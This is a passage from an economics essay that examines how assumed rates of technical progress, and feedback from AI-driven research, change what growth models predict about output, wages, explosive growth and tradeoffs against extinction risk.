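The first row starts from measured TFP growth, 0.9% a year since 1987 and 1.2% since 1950, and adds the forecasts of AI's effect from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel. The second subtracts computer makers' contribution from that growth and leaves out the forecasts. The third uses Jones and Tonetti's March estimates of what remains after machines and automation, which run from −0.1% to 1.1% a year for values of the elasticity σ up to 0.3. With σ at 0.5, the remainder is −0.9% a year. That would mean general technology has got worse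 for 70 years, which is hard to believe, so it is more reasonable to doubt the elasticity or ChatGPT's count.

Many forecasts of growth with AI are higher than this. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline. If the workforce grows by 0.5% a year, a Solow model would need neutral progress of roughly 2.3% to 3% a year to produce growth of 4% to 5%. Setting g that high would in effect include automation in A, and would assume that workers and owners of capital gain equally.

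AI's small share of the economy may not last either. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from companies' investment that AI could make up 8% to 39% of the economy by 2030. At 8%, by Hulten's theorem, a 49% yearly gain in hardware alone would add 3.2 percentage points to annual growth. Past data can't rule this out because, as Bayesian Investor objects, the series that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023.

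But AI can reach 8% of the economy only by doing many more tasks than it does now, and a modeller should represent that directly rather than raise AI's weight by hand. When Luduvice and Pinheiro double the weight in their model, output falls by 1.9% because the economy comes to depend on an input it has very little of. In a task model, the weight rises by itself as machines become cheap enough to use.

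## Whether the assumed growth rate changes the conclusions

Changing the assumed rate of technical progress can reverse some conclusions about AI and growth, including whether wages rise or fall. For other conclusions, the rate affects only how soon the results arrive, so disagreements over chip prices and learning curves are only about dates.

### One rate or several

In the example of bookkeepers and plumbers, based on Restrepo's model, output and wages depend only on the amount of compute. If compute doubles every two years instead of every year, machines take over the same tasks in the same order, but the process takes twice as long.

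That example contains a single rate. Most growth models contain several, such as the rate of population growth, the rate at which machines wear out and the interest rate. Doubling every rate would make everything happen twice as fast. Doubling only the rate of technical progress changes its ratio to the others, and some results depend on those ratios.

The claim that the rate affects only speed therefore needs four premises:

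- The conclusion is about a direction, such as whether wages rise, or about a long-run limit, and not about what happens by 2040.
- A higher rate makes the results arrive sooner or scales them up in proportion.
- The rate stays above zero.
- No other rate affects the conclusion.

### A small fixed factor

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek work out what full automation does to growth when one input, such as land, is in fixed supply. If land earns 5% of income, output is

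Y = A × F(K, L)^0.95 × W^0.05

where W is land and F combines capital and labour. Before automation, capital earns 33% of income. As in the Solow model, output then grows at g/0.67 if the population is constant. After automation machines can do everything that people do, so capital's share approaches 95% and growth approaches g/0.05. (These rates compound continuously, so 20% means 22% over twelve months.)

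| g | Growth before | Growth after | Acceleration | Acceleration if the population grows 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 10% | 13-fold | 6-fold |
| 1% | 1.5% | 20% | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| 2% | 3.0% | 40% | 13-fold | 10-fold |

With a constant population, g cancels out, and the acceleration is 13-fold at any positive rate. All four premises hold.

When the population also grows, the acceleration depends on g, as the last column shows. Population growth raises economic growth before automation but has almost no effect afterwards, when machines do nearly all the work. When technology improves more slowly, population growth accounts for a larger share of the original growth, so automation speeds up growth by less.

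The 13-fold acceleration is also a long-run limit that the economy could take a very long time to reach, so the formula g/0.05 is of little use for forecasting the next few decades. Suppose that capital is still worth three years of output just after automation, people save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines do nearly all the work and g is 1%, output grows by only 2.6% a year at first. For capital to grow at the long-run rate of 20% a year, output per unit of capital has to rise from a third to 1.25, and technology raises it by less than 1% a year. Growth takes about 80 years to reach 8%, or about 30 years if g is 2%.

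If g is zero, output rises to a ceiling and stays there, with or without automation. Suppose instead that g starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, so that technology improves by a third in total. This would eventually make output about 1.5 times higher without automation and about 320 times higher with it, though growth would still end. A modeller who assumed a permanent g of 1% would be wrong about long-run growth but right that automation greatly magnifies the effect of technology.

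### When land is harder to replace

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else, which keeps land's share of income at 5% however scarce land becomes. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates for energy that are well below one over short periods and rise over longer ones. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in everything else would raise output only 17-fold, and land's share would rise to 84%. No quantity of machines could raise output more than 20-fold. Further growth would depend on how quickly people learned to get more out of the same land and materials. That rate is also set outside the model, and if it is low, a high g for machines can't make up for it.

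The economy could probably grow a lot before such limits matter. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in that share. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu point out that buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Sunlight supplies at least a thousand times as much energy as people use. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 10% to 33% chance that scarce inputs would prevent explosive growth, which they define as growth above 30% a year.

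But growth of 20% a year would use up even a hundredfold margin in 23 years, if each unit of output kept needing the same amount of land. At 10% a year it would take 46 years. Faster progress also means reaching the limit sooner, and the economy might run short of land before it had spent long on the path that g/0.05 describes.

### Machines that build machines

Without a fixed factor, the difference between zero and positive progress is larger. The simplest case in Trammell and Korinek is

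Y = AK + BL

where machines and people are perfect substitutes, and B is the output of one worker. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output and machines wear out at a rate δ, capital eventually grows at sA − δ. When A is constant and large enough, this is ordinary exponential growth. When A itself grows, even slowly, each generation of machines reproduces faster than the last.

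| | No technical progress | Progress at any constant positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land earns 5% of income | Output levels off | Exponential growth |
| No fixed factor | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |

People may save less as they get richer, which would slow the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek show that this can't stop the acceleration unless people's willingness to postpone consumption falls towards zero quickly enough.

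The table makes the sign of g look more important than it would be in practice. Suppose that output initially grows by 20% a year and machines don't wear out. If A grows by 0.1% a year, output growth rises to 20.6% after 30 years, which is barely different from a constant 20%. If A grows by 1% a year, output growth rises to 27%, and output is about two and a half times higher than with 0.1%. Classifying growth as exponential or superexponential therefore separates zero from 0.1%, although the difference hardly matters for a generation or more, and groups 0.1% with 1%, although the difference is large within 30 years.

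### Explosive growth with constant technology

Technical progress isn't necessary for very fast growth if machines are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu use the function Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3 with A constant, where L includes both people and AI workers. An AI worker costs c dollars, mostly for chips and electricity. If people divide their investment between AI workers and other capital in the way that maximises growth, then in the long run

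growth = 1,262 × s / c^0.7 − the rate at which capital wears out

The number 1,262 comes from fitting A to American output, employment and capital in 2019. The estimate of c is $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and the assumption that an AI needs 10^15 operations per second to match a human brain. If it needs ten times as many, c is $150,000.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if people save 20% and nothing wears out |
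| --- | --- |
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $6,000 | 57% |

The last row applies if the whole cost has fallen as much as the cost of AI computing fell between 2023 and 2025 in Epoch AI's figures.

These growth rates are optimistic, because Erdil and Besiroglu leave depreciation out of their main calculation. If capital wears out at 10% a year, growth in the middle row falls from 30% to 20%. If it wears out at 30% a year, growth falls to zero, and people would have to save 40% of output to restore the original rate. Delays between investing and having a working machine also lower growth. By the formula in their appendix, an average delay of two years lowers it from 30% to 21%.

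The model also treats growth in the number of workers as growth in output, whoever consumes it. Doubling the number of workers who make the same goods doesn't obviously make each person much better off. Erdil and Besiroglu concede part of this, but reply that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. That seems right for houses and medical care, though it can't be right for goods that people value because others don't have them.

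Outside progress still determines when AI workers become cheap enough. If computing prices halve every 2.5 years, as the paper assumes, the cost of an AI worker falls from $150,000 to $15,000 in about eight years. If they halve every five years, it takes about 17. The slower rate only delays explosive growth, provided prices keep falling until then. If prices continued to halve every 2.5 years afterwards, the growth rate would double about every three and a half years.

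### Wages and the gap between two rates

In the simplest model, Y = AK + BL, the wage is B. Better machines don't affect it, because nothing that people do depends on how many machines there are. In reality people work with tools, and cheap robots compete with tools for investment. Another of Trammell and Korinek's models includes this:

Y = A × tools^α × (people + θ × robots)^(1−α)

Here robots are the capital that replaces people, and θ is the number of people that a unit of it can replace. When θ rises, a given amount of saving yields more robot labour, so firms invest in more robots and have fewer tools per worker, human or robot. That lowers the wage. General progress, a rise in A, raises it. Once firms use robots, the two effects add up to

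growth of wages = growth of A − α × growth of θ

With α at one third and general progress of 1% a year, wages rise if robots improve by less than 3% a year and fall if they improve by more. If robots improve by 6% a year, wages fall by 1% a year. Doubling the rates of both general progress and robot improvement makes wages fall twice as fast, but tripling only the rate of general progress makes them rise by 1% a year. To predict whether wages will rise or fall, a modeller has to know both rates well enough to compare them.

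The date of the transition in this model is less sensitive. Even if θ never improves, general progress makes people richer and raises wages until a robot is worth its price. Firms start to buy robots when capital per worker reaches a certain level. If that level is ten times the starting one, reaching it takes about 150 years with general progress of 1% a year and about 75 years with 2%. With no progress, capital per worker may level off before reaching it, and then firms never buy robots.

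A fixed factor changes the result for wages again. In the economy with land, people respond to general progress by building more machines until the return on capital falls back to what savers require. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, general progress has no long-run effect on wages. Wages instead grow at the rate people improve minus the rate machines improve. If machines kept improving at least three percentage points a year faster than people, as Jones and Tonetti estimate they did in the past, wages would fall by at least 3% a year.

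Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption, and relaxing it can matter more than changing any of the rates. With land at 5% of income and progress only in machines, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20 and fall if it is above. This threshold is the same whether machines improve by 1% or 10% a year.

### Hanson's model with slower computer progress

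Hanson gets growth of 45% a year by assuming that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 35% a year. His formulas give very different results when prices fall more slowly. The calculations below keep his other assumptions, including general progress of 1% and population growth of 1.5% a year. The last row is for a machine that can do any job and costs $2 million today, with a worker earning $50,000 and an interest rate of 5%.

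| Fall in computer prices each year | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth before machines replace people | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Growth afterwards | 4.3% | 16% | 45% |
| Change in wages afterwards | 0% | −10% | −35% |
| Years until firms buy the machine | 51 | 15 | 7 |

Automation speeds up growth in every column, but by a factor of 1.5 in the first and more than ten in the last. Calling both "faster growth" would hide the result that made the paper interesting.

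Whether wages fall depends entirely on the sign of the change in computer prices, because wages in this economy follow those prices. When computer prices are constant, wages level off, even though output per person grows by almost 3% a year. In the first column, the worker's pay doubles to $100,000 over 51 years, then stays there once firms start to buy machines.

If some jobs remain for people only, wages rise whether or not computer prices fall. In Hanson's variation, which gives those jobs an exponent of 0.05, wages rise by 2.3% a year when computer prices are constant and by 30% a year when they fall by 35%. The direction of wages then depends on whether customers insist on human service, and the exogenous rate affects only how fast wages change.

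A more extreme case is an end to all progress, in general technology as well as computers. Whether firms adopted machines would then depend on prices at that moment. With interest at 5%, a machine that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year is worth buying below $1 million if its price is constant, but only below $125,000 if its price is falling by 35% a year. An unexpected end to progress in computers could therefore bring adoption forward, because firms that had been waiting for a cheaper machine would have no reason to wait.

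If the machine costs $2 million when progress stops, firms may never buy it. Population growth without technical progress lowers wages in this model by about 0.7% a year, as more people share the same fixed resources, so the machine becomes less attractive over time. But savers in a stagnant economy would probably accept a lower interest rate, and at 2.5% the machine would already break even. Either way, growth wouldn't take off, because with no progress of either kind the formula for the machine economy gives a growth rate of zero.

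### Automation against saving

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study a race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises at an exogenous rate, which they compare with Moore's law.

Automation lets abundant capital do more of the work, which raises output and the value of whatever people still do, but it also lowers their pay by crowding them into fewer tasks. More capital raises wages as long as labour is the scarcer input. But if automation runs far enough ahead of investment, so few tasks are left for people that some workers have to compete with machines, and then everyone's wage falls to what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

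The long-run outcome depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. In the first case, some tasks always remain, and machines take over a constant percentage of them each year. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and capital can grow by up to 18% a year. (A machine produces output worth half its cost each year. Subtracting 10% for wear and 4% for impatience leaves 36%, which they divide by a risk-aversion parameter of two.) With these values, their formulas give the following long-run wage growth.

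| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | none, after a collapse |

Up to 9%, automation is the bottleneck, and faster automation raises wages. Above 9%, investment can't keep up, and faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18%, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there. (The paper states that labour's share of income goes to one in the range between 9% and 18%. It must go to zero, since output grows by 18% a year and wages by less.)

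Doubling the rate of automation from 1% to 2% would double wage growth, but doubling it from 10% to 20% would turn rapid wage growth into a collapse. A modeller who tried only the first change might wrongly conclude that the rate only scales the results. Jones and Tonetti estimate the historical rate at 1.7% a year, which would have to rise about fivefold before faster automation began to hurt wages. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact thresholds, since they would be 4% and 8% if a machine produced 30% of its cost in a year instead of 50%.

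If machines can eventually do every task, the assumed rate of progress matters much less. Korinek and Suh simulate economies that reach full automation in 20 years and in five, and wages collapse before that point in both. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years, and output then grows by 18% a year. Korinek and Suh prove that no pattern of saving can prevent the collapse, because more capital no longer makes labour scarce once machines can do everything. The speed of automation still matters to people alive at the time, since slower automation gives them more years of high wages but also lower output.

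A temporary burst of automation can also push wages down. In one simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but leave a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, concludes that wages may decline even if full automation never happens.

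With a fixed factor added, automation appears to win the race. The simulation assumes that minerals earn 10% of income and that machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, as in the first case. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people earn only the return on capital. Korinek and Suh prove that this eventually happens at any speed of automation, if the share of tasks left for people shrinks towards zero.

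But that result depends on holding general technology constant. If a fixed factor earns 10% of income, capital can grow at ten times the rate of general progress, by the same formula as for land. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, general progress of slightly more than 0.1% a year is enough for capital to grow faster than the remaining tasks shrink. Wages then keep rising in the long run, whereas with no general progress they fall.

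### Growth as a reason to accept risk

The assumed growth rate can also change what a model recommends. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI that runs the economy. With it, growth could be 20% to 30% a year, in line with past growth in computing. They simulate rates from 5% to 40%.

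The answer depends on a parameter, θ, that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed, and when it is below 1, each doubling adds more wellbeing than the last. The table gives the highest acceptable probability of immediate extinction when the planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

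| Growth with AI | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 0.11% |
| 10% | anything below 100% | 20% | 0.18% |
| 20% | anything below 100% | 35% | 0.25% |
| 40% | anything below 100% | 53% | 0.30% |

Suppose the true risk is 25%. A planner with θ = 1 rejects the AI if it brings growth of 10% but accepts it at 20%, so the assumed growth rate reverses the decision. With θ = 1.5, the planner rejects even a 1% risk at every growth rate in the table. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above one, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support. On that view, the uncertainty about growth hardly matters. But they warn that nobody knows whether a person's attitude to ordinary risks is a good guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

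The discount rate causes a sharp break in the first column of probabilities. When θ is below one, wellbeing eventually grows at (1 − θ) times the growth rate of consumption, or 3% a year when θ = 0.7 and consumption grows 10% a year. This growth cancels the discounting, so the value of the future becomes infinite, and any chance of reaching that future outweighs any risk short of certain extinction. I take this as a reason to distrust the calculation rather than as advice, but it shows how a result can depend on one rate relative to another.

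Faster growth can also increase the risk of extinction. In another of their scenarios, the AI ignores the side effects of growth, so the annual risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at the subsistence level, humanity's expected survival time is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so raising growth from 10% to 40% halves it. A planner with θ = 0.7 still finds the AI more attractive when growth is faster, because the extra consumption comes sooner. A planner with θ = 1.5 rejects the AI at any growth rate unless consumption has almost no effect on risk.

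### Conclusions sorted by what they need from the rate

| Conclusion | What matters about the assumed rate |
| --- | --- |
| Automation eventually raises growth 13-fold, with land earning 5% and a constant population | Its sign |
| Growth keeps accelerating when machines replace people and nothing is in fixed supply | Its sign |
| Wages fall in Hanson's economy once machines can do every job | The sign of the fall in computer prices |
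| Long-run growth passes 30% a year, with land earning 5% | Its size: general progress of at least 1.3% |
| Automation raises growth tenfold in Hanson's model | Its size: computer prices that fall by about a third a year |
| A planner with θ = 1 accepts a 25% risk of extinction | Its size: growth somewhere between 10% and 20% |
| Wages rise when robots can do any job and nothing is in fixed supply | Its relation to another rate: general progress above a third of robots' progress |
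| Wages keep rising when some tasks always remain for people | Its relation to another rate: automation slower than the growth of capital |
| Wages fall to the return on capital when machines can do every task in Korinek and Suh's main model | Nothing |
| Output grows by 30% a year when an AI worker costs $15,000, people save 20% and nothing wears out | Nothing |
| A planner with θ = 1.5 rejects a 1% risk of extinction | Nothing, for growth between 5% and 40% |

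## Models in which progress responds to the economy

A rate of progress set outside the model can't rise when AI starts to do research or fall when investment falls. Economists who let progress respond in these ways get results that differ widely from one another. In some models a little automation sets off explosive growth, while in others output stays within a few percent of its path under a fixed rate of progress for twenty years.

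### Learning by doing

Hanson tried a version of his model in which both kinds of technology improve with practice. General technology, A, rises with the economy's total output to date, raised to a power φ. The price of computers, P, falls with the number of computers ever made, raised to a power ψ, as in Wright's law. He set φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89, values that reproduce his starting economy, in which A improves by 1% a year, computer prices halve every two years, and output doubles every 16 years.

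He then moved a little of the work from people to machines, by lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 and raising computers' from 0.02 to 0.029. With fixed rates of progress, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 14. With learning by doing, it falls to 13 months. At a labour exponent of 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and growth accelerates without limit.

The cause is a single term in the growth formula.

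1. In steady growth, cumulative output grows as fast as output, so A grows at φ times that rate.
2. The stock of computers grows at the rate of output growth plus the rate at which computer prices fall.
3. Prices fall at ψ times the growth rate of the stock. Together with step 2, this means that the stock grows at 1/(1−ψ) times the rate of output, or about nine times as fast.
4. Substituting into the production function gives

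   growth of Y = (labour's exponent × population growth) / (1 − 0.5 − φ − computers' exponent/(1−ψ))

(The paper has output where step 3 has the stock of computers, but its final formula is correct.)

The last term in the denominator multiplies the weight on computers by nine. More computers make computers cheaper, so people buy more of them, which makes them cheaper again. Moving 0.009 of weight to computers therefore takes about 0.08 off the denominator, which was only 0.087. In the fixed-rate formula, the same change lowers the denominator from 0.48 to 0.471.

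This result holds only if experience explains all past progress. A ψ of 0.89 means computer prices fall by 46% with each doubling of cumulative production. In the study of American war production, experience explained roughly half of the fall in costs. The middle column below applies that split, attributing half of the progress in both kinds of technology to experience and treating the other half as exogenous.

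| Labour's exponent | Doubling time, fixed rates | Half learning | All learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 14 years | 13 years | accelerates without limit |
| 0.20 | 8 years | 6 years | accelerates without limit |
| 0 | 18 months | accelerates without limit | accelerates without limit |

With half learning, steady growth ends only when labour's exponent falls below about 0.06, after machines have taken over three quarters of what people do. Explosive growth is still possible, but it requires far more automation than in Hanson's example.

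Both versions fit the same past data, but they also predict different effects from slower population growth. In the all-learning formula, economic growth is proportional to population growth, so halving population growth would halve economic growth, from 4.3% to about 2.2%. With fixed rates, economic growth would fall only to 3.9%.

### The research equation

Most models of endogenous progress use research instead of practice. The usual equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

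growth of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant. λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and β = 3 from earlier estimates for their simulations. With those values, research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep growth constant.

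If research effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If λ/β is one third, for example, research effort that grows by 3% a year leads to technology growth of 1% a year. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research produces the progress, but the long-run rate of progress depends on growth in the research workforce, and therefore on population growth.

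This also explains why a fixed rate has worked well in the past, since it describes progress well as long as research effort grows at a steady pace. Suppose that software efficiency and the effort spent on it have both been tripling every year, and that λ and β are both one. If effort then stopped growing, software would become about 6.5 times more efficient over the next five years, whereas a fixed rate would imply a factor of 243.

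AI might make research effort itself depend on technology. If a 1% improvement in A raises research effort by ε%, the growth rate of A changes by about λε − β percent. It rises if

(λ/β) × ε > 1

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even if people add no more researchers or chips. They point out that fully automating research isn't enough to produce it. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Then ε is one, and the outcome depends on whether λ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, progress would slow down despite full automation. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow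 once machines could design better machines.

### Research spending in GATE

Epoch AI's simulation model GATE has one research equation for hardware and another for software. H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and S is how much each operation accomplishes relative to the start of the simulation. Effective compute therefore costs 1/(H × S) per unit. For hardware the equation is

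growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × ceiling factor

where θ is a constant and φ plays the part of β above. The ceiling factor falls from one to zero as hardware approaches a maximum that the user sets. When hardware is halfway there on a logarithmic scale, progress runs at half the speed it would otherwise have. Software has the same kind of equation with its own parameters.

An imaginary planner decides how much to spend on hardware research, software research, chips and other capital to maximise people's wellbeing over time. Cheaper effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. Several things besides the ceilings limit this feedback. Buying chips faster raises their cost more than proportionally, because a chip factory takes around two years to build. Chips also lose 30% of their capacity a year, and waste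 heat limits total computing to about 2 × 10^38 operations a year.

A planner would spend more on research than real companies do, because companies can't collect all the benefits of their discoveries. Epoch AI offers an optional setting that makes the planner undervalue research.

Unlike a model with fixed rates, GATE can be used to estimate, for example, how much a slump in AI investment would delay later progress. But the estimate depends on parameters that are harder to measure than a price trend. GATE also keeps one exogenous rate, because it holds general productivity constant and so assumes zero technical progress outside computing. AI therefore can't speed up progress in fields such as medicine or materials science, and the current version doesn't let AI automate research in them.

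### Linked research sectors

Better chips help software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the conditions under which such links produce explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply their result to AI.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software progress by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in software speeds up chip progress by 0.3%. Ideas also get harder to find, so each 1% advance in software slows further software progress by 0.4%, and each 1% advance in chips slows further chip progress by 0.5%.

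1. Software improves by 1%, which speeds up chip progress by 0.3%.
2. Chips can then get 0.6% better (0.3/0.5) before the growing difficulty cancels that boost.
3. Chips that are 0.6% better let software get 0.75% better (0.6 × 0.5/0.4) in the same way.

The original 1% comes back as 0.75%, so the effect shrinks on each round and progress eventually fades. If AI became more useful in chip design, raising the 0.3 to 0.5, the 1% would come back as 1.25% and progress would accelerate, although neither field could accelerate alone.

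With more than two fields, a matrix records how strongly the level of each technology affects the yearly improvement in itself and in every other technology. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much the whole network amplifies a gain, is greater than one.

Chips, data and research budgets can also be part of the network, since richer AI companies buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration then depends on the combined strength of several feedback loops. In one, better AI improves algorithms, which in turn improve AI. In the others, better AI earns money that pays for more computing and data. Together, the loops can produce acceleration even when the research loop alone is too weak to do so.

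Making the growth rate of chips exogenous removes these feedback loops. In the example, software's growth rate would settle at 1.25 times that of chips, no matter how useful AI became in chip design.

### Science done with compute

Restrepo extends his model to science in this way. Output is now multiplied by a level of technology, Z, which improves according to the research equation with λ = 1. Before AI can do science, the number of scientists limits progress. Once AI can do all the necessary scientific work, compute takes their place, and in the long run

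growth of Z = growth of compute / β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

With β = 3 and compute growing by 30% a year, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 40% a year, even if the population doesn't grow. It is best to split compute between science and production. With those numbers, a discount rate of 2% and wellbeing that rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best long-run share for science is about a quarter by Restrepo's formula. An economy that starts with relatively undeveloped science should give science a larger share at first.

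Growth never explodes here, because better technology raises output but doesn't add chips. If people instead spent a fixed share of output on chips at a constant price, the higher output would pay for more chips, which would allow more AI science, and growth would accelerate whatever the value of β. If land also earned 5% of income and nothing could replace it easily, as in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, growth would still accelerate for any β below 20. The finding that AI science doesn't cause an explosion therefore comes from the assumed path of compute, and is little evidence of how productive that science is.

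### Slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti let output fund research and still find very little acceleration in growth for decades. In the simulations they published in January 2026, people spend a fixed share of output on research and another fixed share on new capital. Research produces ideas that improve machines much faster than they improve people. Machines take over tasks in both research and ordinary production.

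They fitted the model to their estimates of American automation, in which the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In the baseline, growth in output per person rises from about 1.4% a year to 1.8% in 2040 and 2.4% in 2060. Output is 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would be with constant growth.

What happens to the hardest tasks makes almost no difference for the first 75 years. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions:

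- Machines eventually do every task. Growth becomes explosive.
- People keep 3% of tasks for ever. Growth rises above 5% a year, then falls to the 0.5% a year at which people improve.
- The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth still accelerates without limit, though more slowly than with full automation.

Growth accelerates slowly because the tasks are hard to substitute for each other. The simulations use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Even if infinitely productive machines did 95% of all tasks, weighted by importance, output would be limited to 20 times what the remaining 5% could support alone. Jones concludes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority" of these weak links.

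The simulation's reliability depends on its assumption that automation continues roughly as it has since 1950, and that history comes from ChatGPT's count of tasks. In a later, faster scenario, AI brings "Moore's Law Everywhere" and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, who describes that scenario, expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Both accept that tasks people still do will hold back growth, but they disagree about how long people will be needed for them.

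### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the research loop from data on AI companies. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

- The return to research, λ/β, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year.
- The response of research effort to capability is unknown.
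- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5 index points for each unit of efficiency on a natural logarithmic scale. A tripling adds about seven points.

The product exceeds one if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

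They roughly estimate the actual response by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with it. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

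The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also needs computing for experiments, which faster engineers don't supply. An earlier estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor has that weight in research, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort by only 59%, or 3% per point.

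But the 15% threshold may also be too high, because it is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. It is therefore unclear from current data whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, though the central estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is that it hasn't. They also expect the response to rise as models improve. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

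A modeller who uses a fixed rate measured before AI helped with research could set it much too low, even if feedback is below the threshold for an explosion. At 9% per point and a return of one, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further gain of almost 0.6%, which leads to another, and so on. Together with the first, these gains total about 2.4%, so in the long run algorithms would improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI's help. At 3% per point, they would improve 1.2 times as fast.

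The loops through revenue and investment add to the research loop. If the research loop contributes about 0.6, the others would have to contribute 0.4 for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating them to future work. These loops are probably slower, because a company has to raise money and build data centres before it benefits.

Several things could also stop an acceleration after it starts. AI may improve only some parts of model training. If half the computation goes to a process that AI can optimise and half to one that it can't, making the first infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Better algorithms may need more training compute before they help, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Local opposition can also block new data centres, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first quarter of 2026.

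An acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI can practise improving them. It may take much longer to learn how to run a clinic or negotiate a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which raise GDP. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate soon.

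### When a fixed rate is good enough

The error from assuming a fixed rate of progress builds up with each doubling of the technology. If feedback raises the rate by 7% every time a technology doubles, the rate is about twice as high after ten doublings. General productivity that grows by 1% a year takes 70 years to double once, so a fixed rate would be accurate enough for any ordinary forecast. Software efficiency that triples every year doubles ten times in a little over six years, so the same feedback can be too strong to ignore in AI even if it is negligible for most of the economy.

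The error also matters less while AI is a small sector. Better AI hardware added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025. If the hardware had improved twice as fast as a modeller assumed, the growth forecast would have been about 0.3 points too low. If AI made up 8% of the economy, the same mistake would make the forecast more than three points a year too low.

In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, feedback is weak enough that assuming constant growth would underestimate output in 2040 by only about 4%. That error is smaller than the uncertainty in most twenty-year forecasts. In their fastest scenario, constant growth would be a poor approximation well before 2040.

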